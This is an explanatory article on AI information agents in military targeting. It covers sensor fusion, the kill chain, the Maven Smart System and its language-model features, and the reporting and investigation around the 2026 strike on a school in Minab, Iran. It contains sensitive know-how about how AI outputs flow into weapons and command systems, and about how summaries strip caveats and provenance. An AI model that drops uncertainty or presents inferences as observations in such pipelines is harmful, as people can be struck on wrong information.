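# AI Agents That Turn Sensor, Social Media and Intelligence Data into Input for Weapons and Command Systems

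## What an information agent does and who uses its output

A military information agent is software that finds, collects and interprets data and passes the result to a person or another system. The data may be drone video, radar returns, intercepted calls, patrol reports or posts on social media. The result may be a marker on a map, a list of people, a set of coordinates or a choice between two plans of attack. The agent does not fire weapons itself, but officers choose targets from its output, and some command systems and weapons read that output directly, so a software error can lead to a strike on the wrong place.

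Armed forces have used computerised decision aids since the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Developers now train models on data to recognise vehicles in video, pick out words in radio traffic and, with large language models (LLMs), draft summaries and briefings. The US military's Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender are among the most widely reported examples. Outsiders know more about some of these systems than others, because much of the design is classified and many public descriptions come from the companies that sell them. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they had to extrapolate for the more secret systems.

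### Direct, collect, process

*Teaming up with information agents* (2021), by van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht of the Dutch institute TNO, defines an information agent by where it works. The definition is based on the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, the American colonel John Boyd's model of how a fighter gets from seeing something to acting on it. An information agent goes through the whole cycle inside networks and databases, whereas a robot observes and acts in the physical world, which limits its speed. Spam filters and malware both fit the definition, but the paper's main example is intelligence collection.

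That work has three phases. In the *direct* phase, the agent or its user decides which sources might be relevant, such as certain camera streams and Twitter feeds. In the *collect* phase, the agent searches those sources for relevant items, such as a single post. In the *process* phase, it checks each item's reliability and may count the item as support for a hypothesis about what is happening. The answer can raise a new question, which starts the cycle again. Van Diggelen and colleagues built a test tool around one such case, in which someone has spotted an unknown drone near a military site and the user must work out whether the sighting means an attack, espionage or a false alarm.

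A user can run the tool by hand, leave it to the agents, or share the work with them. When the agents worked alone, the user could not correct their mistakes, keep them out of sensitive sources, or guide them with experience or a hunch. These are the designers' observations, not experimental results, because the agents were simulated and the researchers had yet to measure which arrangement worked best. The observations are still useful because mistakes in collecting data are harder to check later than mistakes in interpreting it. Somebody can reread a post that the agent misread, since it stays in the file, but the file contains nothing from a camera that the agent never opened.

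### What a language model adds

In older systems, programmers had to fix the goals beforehand, such as raising an alert when something crosses a perimeter or a battery runs low. A commander could not tell the system midway through an operation to look for a hostage. Davidovic (2026) uses that case to explain the appeal of LLM-based agents in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*. In the example, a commander says in plain language that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches the available feeds, finds that three cameras caught a bit of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and returns a probable answer with its reasons.

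Such an agent combines a language model with tools, memory and an orchestrator. The *model* interprets the request and proposes the next step. The *tools* are anything the model can call on, such as a database, a search function or a camera it can point. The *memory* holds the steps so far and, in some designs, material from earlier days. The *orchestrator* is the control loop that splits the task, assigns the pieces to tools or other agents (subagents), checks the results, and repeats these steps until the result meets the goal.

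*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that picks its own sources also determines what information the commander will have to reason from. Much of the *direct* phase then moves from an analyst to software. An agent's memory has a similar effect. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent rates a sector's threat level low, then raises it six hours later because a similar radar pattern preceded an ambush in a previous engagement. An officer who has just come on watch sees the new rating but may not know that it is based on an earlier ambush.

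It is unclear how much of this is in service. The American arms company Anduril sells a command platform, Lattice, which it says integrates thousands of sensors and weapons. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that an LLM-based agent is at its core. She notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy commits the department to developing agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

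### Different inputs, one picture

Drone video is a stream of pixels that arrives within seconds if the link is good, while a satellite image has to wait for the satellite's next pass. Radar gives distance, direction and speed, even at night, but it usually can't show what a truck is carrying. Software or a linguist has to transcribe and translate an intercepted call before most other programs can use it. Wood and colleagues warn that a system poorly trained in a dialect can flag a harmless local expression as suspect. A patrol's report is free text, perhaps written hours later, with phrases like "a small convoy" instead of a number. Anyone can write an online post, its timestamp shows when it was posted rather than when the event happened, and the photograph may be from another year.

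Data fusion combines such reports into one estimate of which objects are present and where they are. Its most basic problem is deciding whether two reports concern the same object. In an example from Davidovic, a radar detects a vehicle moving at 45 miles per hour, and a camera tracker detects one moving at 38. The system must decide whether the sensors detected one vehicle or two.

Whether the readings come from one vehicle or two depends on how large each sensor's errors tend to be. Suppose the radar's typical error (its standard deviation) is 2 mph, the camera's is 5 mph, and the errors are independent. If both sensors watched one vehicle, their readings would typically differ by √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 mph. A gap of 7 mph is then unremarkable, and the system can merge the reports. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its squared error gives a joint estimate of 44 mph, close to the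 radar's figure because the radar is more precise. If the camera's error were also 2 mph, the typical difference would fall to 2.8 mph. The 7 mph gap would then be two and a half times the typical difference, and two vehicles would be a serious possibility.

Delay can also explain the gap. A car pulling away gains 7 mph in two or three seconds, and the camera feed may lag by that much. In Davidovic's sketch, the LLM-based agent describes the situation to the component that reconciles the readings, and that component then attributes the difference to delay and viewing angle. Without the language model, engineers would have to write a rule for each pair of sensors.

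If the system mistakes one truck for two, a convoy looks larger on the map than it is. If it merges two vehicles into one, a vehicle disappears from the map, and a family car can be labelled as the army truck beside it. Waiting would often show whether there are one or two vehicles, since two vehicles whose speeds differ by 7 mph move almost 190 metres apart in a minute, but armies buy these systems for their speed.

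Some conflicts between sources can't be resolved by calculation. In another of Davidovic's examples, a drone feed shows four vehicles, a patrol describes a small convoy, and an intercept about fuel does not fit the count. An older system would probably display the reading with the highest confidence. An LLM-based agent could infer from the mismatch that some trucks are under cover and write that into its assessment. The inference might be right, but no sensor detected the hidden trucks, and unless the agent labels them as an inference, the next reader will take them for an observation.

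### From detection to damage assessment

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The American steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table follows the September 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint targeting manual. The Pentagon has since updated its targeting doctrine and foresees a larger role for AI, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report.

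| Step | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The commander's priorities, collection plans, first detections | A potential target, as a nomination for further development |
| Fix | The nomination and more sensor data | Positive identification, a location precise enough for an attack, an estimate of the time available |
| Track | The identified target and its position | A continuous track, updates to the time window |
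| Target | The located target, restrictions such as the no-strike list, the forces available | A validated target, a weapon match, a collateral damage estimate, a decision |
| Engage | The approval and the selected option | The order and the strike |
| Assess | The strike | A first damage estimate, in some cases a proposal to strike again |

The vehicle from the radar example would enter as a detection. Staff can still discard it, keep watching it, pass it to a slower planning process or put it on the no-strike list. Fusion matters most in the fix step, where staff correlate reports until they have confirmed what the object is and where. If they lose the track, they will probably have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step.

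Specialists then match weapons to the target. For planned strikes, they normally prepare several solutions, ranked by effectiveness, and estimate the collateral damage from each type of weapon. Planners turn these into a recommended course of action, and the commander approves, rejects or changes the draft target list. After the strike, officers generally do not recommend another attack based on the first damage assessment alone, though a confirmed miss can be enough. A program that mistakes a hit for a miss could therefore lead to a second strike.

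A Joint Chiefs of Staff manual says the target step should end with data "in a format useable by the system or activity that will engage it". The data may therefore go to a guidance computer, and a pair of coordinates alone doesn't express uncertainty. The manual also allows a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons to complete the first five steps alone, with much shorter coordination and approval.

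An error matters more the closer the tool's output is to a strike. Wood and colleagues observe that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool may make the same mistake, equally severe and inaccurate, and that only the significance of the output differs. A wrong vehicle type is a nuisance in a weekly summary, but in a target nomination it can lead to the driver's death.

### Where decision support shades into an autonomous weapon

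*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. A decision-support system gives people information by describing a situation, predicting what may happen or recommending an action. An autonomous weapon, once active, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it.

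American policy also defines autonomous weapons by the operator's role rather than by how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon's 2023 definition covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days of the directive that contains the definition, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

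These definitions work well for one weapon and one operator, but they are harder to apply to a chain of programs. One program might combine the feeds and nominate a truck as a target, another choose the weapon and course of action, and a third send the order to a drone. Each program looks like decision support on its own because it only passes information to the next program or to the drone, and the drone attacks only the target named in the order. But if there is no person between them, the chain as a whole selects and engages targets by itself. Anduril advertises that Lattice can pass tasks to crewed, uncrewed and autonomous equipment, so the connections for such a chain are commercially available, but this does not show that anyone uses them to strike without human approval.

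The line is also unclear on the weapon's side. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises the case of an operator who selects a "target group" and lets a drone's computer vision find the matching formation. Wood and colleagues report that some Ukrainian drones carry modules that continue an attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

Having a person in the chain does not settle the matter either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stressed in a submission to the United Nations that the legal duty remains with the people who use the system. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the human into a passive approver. Davidovic goes further and compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police passed on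 the evidence against him and left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's selection of evidence explains the error. The comparison is convincing when the officer sees only what the agent selected, but much weaker when the officer can open the raw video and has time to review what the agent set aside.

### What condensation removes

Commanders cannot read everything, so staff have long condensed reports for them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe how staff summarize long target folders in short briefs. They keep the folders, so planners later in the process can still consult the detailed information and the reasoning behind a target's nomination.

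Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want AI to do far more of this work. In their example, 40 updates about bridge collapses are replaced by one line telling a battalion commander that the main supply route is compromised and that the system recommends another route within four hours. They have a reasonable case, since research on information overload finds that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. But one line has no room for caveats. Some of the 40 updates might have described damage rather than collapse. Thirty might have come from one drone flight, and counting them as thirty confirmations would be circular reporting.

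Confidence levels disappear just as easily when an agent reduces its findings to a short label. A system might be 90 per cent sure that an object is a truck, 80 per cent sure that it is the truck that left a certain depot, and 80 per cent sure that the depot is military. If each figure assumes that the one before it is right, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent. A report that says only "military truck from the depot" presents this as a fact.

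Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. An analyst who learns that a source was false needs this record to find every conclusion that rests on that source. Matei and Reed propose to judge an AI-assisted command post by the volume of incoming data, the time needed to process it, the time from detection to action, and commanders' trust, including how often they adopt the recommendations. A system could score well on all four measures even if it removed every caveat.

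The risk grows when agents summarise for one another. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical command system in which subagents at the strategic, operational and tactical levels exchange summaries in ordinary language, instead of structured data, through an orchestrator. Structured data can have compulsory fields for source, time and confidence. Without them, an agent that rewrites a summary can drop a word such as "possibly" and the sentence will still read well.

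## Maven Smart System: from many data feeds to a strike option

The Maven Smart System puts most of the steps from sensor to strike on one screen, where US officers find targets, compare ways of attacking them, send the order and look at the result. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The project's first director, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had object-detection software running in Somalia by the end of that year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. Their opinion of it later improved slightly. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so,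 more than half of its detections were wrong.

Google, an early partner in Project Maven, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir became the main contractor and built the display that became the Maven Smart System. Project Maven also includes image-recognition models produced at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Smart System for targeting in 2020. Two years later, the corps used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

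### A launcher appears on the map

US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to Maven by 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on Manson's reporting. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Cukor has said that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

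Connecting the sources saves that time but doesn't correct their faults. If the launcher is moving at 50 kilometres an hour and one feed's clock is a minute off, its position will be wrong by more than 800 metres. Two feeds may carry the same satellite image under different names, which can lead to circular reporting. Building records can also be years out of date. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment found one such record after the strike on a school in Minab.

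Computer-vision models then search the imagery. Engineers train them on millions of labelled images, and the system draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The models let analysts search far more imagery. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of the company's images.

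Launchers are rare, though, so even a model with respectable test scores can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In an invented example, an image contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The model finds 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. It therefore draws 18 correct boxes and about 100 wrong ones, so roughly 85 per cent of the boxes are wrong. It also misses two launchers, which an analyst who checks only the boxes will never find.

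The box appears on a live map that users in different headquarters share, which also shows the positions of friendly units. An officer can switch from satellite image to drone video or radar without leaving the map. Nobody has to describe the launcher over the phone, but two headquarters may agree about it because both have the same wrong information. Empty ground on the map can mean that no school stands there or that nobody has added one to the map.

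Next, an analyst accepts or rejects the label. Kraus, citing the book, reports that one officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A senior targeting officer estimated in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds, which is very little time to find out who works in the warehouse, though it may be plenty to tell a launcher from a crane in a sharp image.

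At this point the analyst has confirmed only what the object is, not that it is a lawful target. An officer later in the process could easily assume the analyst had confirmed both.

### From label to strike

When an officer selects the launcher, the system lists aircraft and other weapons that could hit it. According to CSIS, the user in the Pentagon's public demonstrations compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which platform and munition to assign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also generates courses of action. According to Klare, these cover the direction of attack and the munitions.

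Staff no longer have to look up where each unit is and what it carries, but the ranking depends on what the software sorts by. Say a jet nine minutes away carries a 900-kilogram bomb and a drone 25 minutes away carries a small missile. Sorting by time puts the jet first, although the drone, with its small missile, might leave the warehouse standing. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, includes collateral damage estimates among the AI-enabled tasks in such workflows, so the officer may see an estimate for each option. That estimate depends on correct information about the building. The list includes only weapons for a given strike, so the officer has to think of the option to wait.

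The officer then sends the order from the same screen. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) recounts a Palantir representative's example in which the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, soldiers on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet. According to the U.S. Department of War, a rocket artillery unit in the exercise Scarlet Dragon 26-1 received targeting data through Maven while practising loading and deployment from a transport aircraft.

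A direct link prevents the errors people make when retyping coordinates, but it also passes on wrong coordinates unchanged. Stanley has complained that the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". That was slow, but each person had a chance to notice a mistake. A pilot who receives a finished target in the cockpit may have little to check it against.

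After the strike, officers monitor the effects through the surveillance feeds. Klare writes that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If the launcher was a decoy, its burning remains look like a successful strike, and the real launcher may drop off the list.

A mistake can also have effects after the operation ends. Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA has described how the agency feeds analysts' observations back into its AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. If an analyst wrongly accepts a crane as a launcher and nobody corrects the record, the false label could be used to train a later model.

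### What language models add

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which Maven uses to access language models. Officers can now ask questions in ordinary sentences, such as which launchers near the coast moved at night this week. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. He also said that they can process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. For example, after a computer-vision model has detected a launcher in many separate images, a language model might identify that it returns to the same warehouse every Tuesday.

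Such a pattern may come from how the data was collected. If the satellite passes over the warehouse only on Tuesdays, the data will show the launcher there only on Tuesdays, wherever it is the rest of the week. An analyst who knows the satellite's schedule would spot this quickly. A language model could spot it too, but only if it has the schedule and takes it into account.

CSIS also reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe several tools for users:

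- *Maven Threads* works with documents that users upload, for example a pile of patrol reports.
- *Maven Agent Studio* provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. It comes closest to the LLM-based agent described earlier.
- *Maven Logic* lets people build, test and release functions that run on a language model, without writing code.
- *Machine-Assisted Disclosure* handles requests to share intelligence with allies and includes a policy library that uses a language model.

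No-code tools could help a small staff solve a local problem in an afternoon, but they could leave a command with dozens of home-made assistants that nobody has tested together. Users would also need to retest their assistants whenever the underlying model changed. The Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. Palantir says its software works with many models, but an assistant that gave good answers with one may answer differently with another.

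An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Together, that would be a fiftyfold gain. This is one insider's estimate of how fast targets move through the process.

### Demonstrations and the war in Iran

Much of what is publicly known about Maven's language functions comes from demonstrations. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, gets proposed courses of action and uses the same interface to advance parts of the plan. CSIS notes that the scenario illustrated planned functions. In March 2026 Palantir described an agent that received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. These examples show what the company has built or wants to build, but not how often officers use such advice in combat or how good it is.

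The evidence from the Iran war covers real operations, though most of it comes from officials. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Stanley, the system combined radar signals, imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture and identified the friendly unit best placed to strike.

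Stanley later gave a court a sworn statement about Grok Gov, a government version of the model from Elon Musk's xAI. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reported it as a disclosure that US forces had used Grok to help hit 2,000 targets in four days. In the narrower wording quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley wrote that Maven enabled the strikes and praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible. He gave the statement to support the government's effort to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, so he had a reason to stress the model's military value.

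His account is also hard to reconcile with other reporting. According to news reports, Maven ran on Claude during the war, and CSIS wrote in June that Anthropic had so far powered Maven's language functions. Both models may have been used during those four days, but it is unclear what each one did.

RUSI's researchers say it is unclear how much humans oversaw the AI functions in Iran. It is also unclear whether US forces there used the kind of direct link to a weapon that Palantir described to Rozouvan.

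### Fast compared with what?

The best-known figure for Maven's performance comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from Operation Iraqi Freedom, which had more than 2,000 staff. This compares an exercise with a war, and it counts only the people in the cell, although some of the work has moved elsewhere. For example, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a contract worth up to 708 million dollars over seven years just to label data for Maven's computer-vision models.

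The exercises also measured how long it takes to send a target digitally to the unit that will fire. In the first exercise, in 2020, this took 743 minutes. By August 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute, its deputy commander, General John Cogbill, said in remarks reported by C4ISRNET.

The evidence for the claim of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour is weaker. Tom's Hardware attributed the claim to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and described him as NGA's director. But his successor had taken over the agency the previous November. A very similar figure appears in the 2024 CSET study as a goal for soldiers and software to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, as Army Times reported at the time in *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Software can produce recommendations much faster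 than people can decide on them. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks.

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system. Stanley gives totals of 2,000 targets in the first four days and 13,000 in 38 days. The second figure comes from a September conference covered by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. If all three counts define a target the same way, the pace fell after the first day to an average of at most about 330 a day over the next three. The average for all 38 days was about 340. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and that day's total also depended on the number of aircraft and missiles available.

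These figures measure speed and volume, not how many targets the system or its users identified correctly. The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but Klare points out that The New York Times and other media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

Accuracy figures are much harder to find. The error rate of more than half comes from Maven's early use in Somalia and can't serve as a current estimate, because developers have trained newer models since. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that the agency's models "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figures. A single average would also hide how accuracy varies with conditions. A model might beat analysts at finding tanks in a bare desert and do much worse in snow, smoke or a crowded street.

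NGA also accredits models after evaluating how a programme develops and tests them, Whitworth told Defense Daily. In 2025 he said that the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation is evidence that somebody has examined the testing, but an officer looking at a yellow box still needs to know how often the model is right about that kind of vehicle in that weather.

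### "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was already circulating intelligence products "not touched by human hands" to the top of the US government. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the products carry a label reading "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. An automatically distributed report may still rest on an analyst's interpretation of the image.

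By September 2025, a more specific claim was circulating that Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to the combatant commands by June 2026, with the help of language models. The combatant commands are the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. Tom's Hardware repeated the date in March 2026, along with Whitworth's remark that "no human hands" take part. But Whitworth made that remark in a June 2025 speech, about products that already existed.

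So some machine-generated intelligence was in circulation a year before the supposed start date. It is less certain whether the larger change arrived on time, and statements by NGA officials in 2026 suggest a process that is part automated and part human. Baker said on 16 June that computer vision makes the first pass and helps analysts choose images, and a human expert then works out what they mean. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026), Whitworth's successor told Congress that analysts use detections from programs like Maven to triage, interpret and disseminate intelligence quickly. *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026), published by Breaking Defense, reports that she was also preparing a plan to make NGA an "AI first organization". These statements neither confirm nor rule out that commands began receiving a new stream of fully automatic reports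 in June 2026.

The label is a good idea because it gives the reader a reason to ask for the original image. But a language model summarising the report can omit the label as easily as a word like "possibly".

### Maven in late 2026

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the conference Harper covered that more than 100,000 people now use the Maven Smart System, up from about 50,000 in January. At Central Command in 2024, only about 2,500 of some 13,000 account holders logged in at least a few times a week. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command has the system. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

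In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. That status gives Maven a formal place in the budget and steadier funding. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as an instruction, not a completed step. The Pentagon has requested 2.3 billion dollars in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform.

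Feinberg also moved oversight of the Smart System fully to Stanley's Chief Digital and AI Office, which had shared responsibility for Maven with NGA. The Army manages the contracts. If the box around the launcher is wrong, the explanation could therefore lie with the people who trained the model, with Palantir's integration of the data, or with the officers who accepted the label and ordered the strike. RUSI's researchers insist that commanders and analysts must answer for civilian harm even if nobody explicitly decided to hit that target. To apply this, investigators would need a record of who saw which data and who approved what.

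NATO acquired its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and used it as the main warfighting platform in the exercise Steadfast Duel that October. Members that share the system can still have different safeguards. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that some European militaries have gone further than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically. One army could therefore have an officer check a detected launcher before its location is sent to a fire-control computer, while another sends the location automatically.

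## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. US forces were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard (IRGC) on the same block. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The most detailed account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on people who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry.

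### The school and the naval base

According to that account, two Tomahawk missiles struck the two-storey school and its grounds. Just Security counts three strikes. Jeremy Scahill, a journalist interviewed in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), said a preschool teacher nearby described an explosion that shattered her windows, quickly followed by another.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. But The New York Times (2026) pointed out that only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war, and verified a video of one hitting the base beside the school that day. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that a map of strikes the US military presented on 4 March also had a marker at Minab's location.

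Counts of the dead range from about 150 to more than 180. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Scahill's outlet, Drop Site News, interviewed teachers, parents and first responders and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Amnesty International also reports 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The two counts may come from the same list of names. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of this century by number of children killed.

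The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times also found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017 or earlier. The separation can't be dated exactly from images taken months or years apart, but the school had probably been visibly separate from the base for about nine years when the missiles hit.

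### An investigation without a public report

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. On 11 March The New York Times reported the investigation's preliminary findings that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, and that the agency's "target coding" labelled the school as a military target. Investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command or whether DIA had anything newer. The military then opened a formal investigation. A US official told Michigan Public (2026) that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the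 strike.

A general from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, and the command has held them since. A US official told Cohen the delay was needed to examine the case further, because the failures went back years. By early July, DIA had not begun the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, while the official said the formal investigation replaced the third stage. The sources also said Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although it could have helped others who were still choosing targets in Iran.

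On 13 July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) gave the Pentagon a week to provide the complete report, a public version and a plan to prevent a repetition. On 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after an analyst raised concerns, and set a deadline of 14 August. No public reply to either letter is known. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections. A clause in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, so it could delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete.

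United Nations investigators reported in September that they had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", as quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

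### The record was out of date

The best-supported explanation for the strike is that the targeting record was outdated. Commercial satellite images confirm that the site had changed, and officials told several news organisations that the record had not been updated. The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. These outlets may have shared some sources, but Trump conceded in July that old intelligence might have been the cause.

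At least one analyst had noticed the changes and logged them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the database from which planners draw targets. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to that database. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The senators' letter cites press reports that staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

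An invented example shows how a wrong record can survive several reviews. In 2012 an analyst records every building in a compound as part of a naval base. In 2017 a planner copies the entries into a list of naval targets. In 2021 someone revises the list, checks that the coordinates are complete and that the base is still a priority, and saves it under a new date. Another headquarters imports the list in 2024. By 2026 a planner can find the building on several lists, the newest only two years old, but they all depend on what one analyst saw in 2012, which makes this a case of circular reporting inside a database. The planner needs to know when somebody last looked at the building, but the date on each list only records the last work done on the list itself.

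The Minab record may not have gone through exactly these steps. Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target, which would fit, but he doesn't describe what the reviewers looked at, and they may well have had pictures. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, a New York Times report found that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is odd, because an image from 2018 shows the painted walls and a football pitch. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or the building was in them and nobody recognised it as a school. In the second case, a newer picture would have helped only if someone had also asked what the building was now used for.

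### What Maven did with it

It is less certain that Maven or a language model processed the school as a target, let alone nominated it. According to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets while the database still listed it as an IRGC facility. It "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". That wording does not make clear whether software ranked the site highly or people picked it from a list. The Pentagon has not confirmed that the record passed through Maven or that an algorithm proposed the strike.

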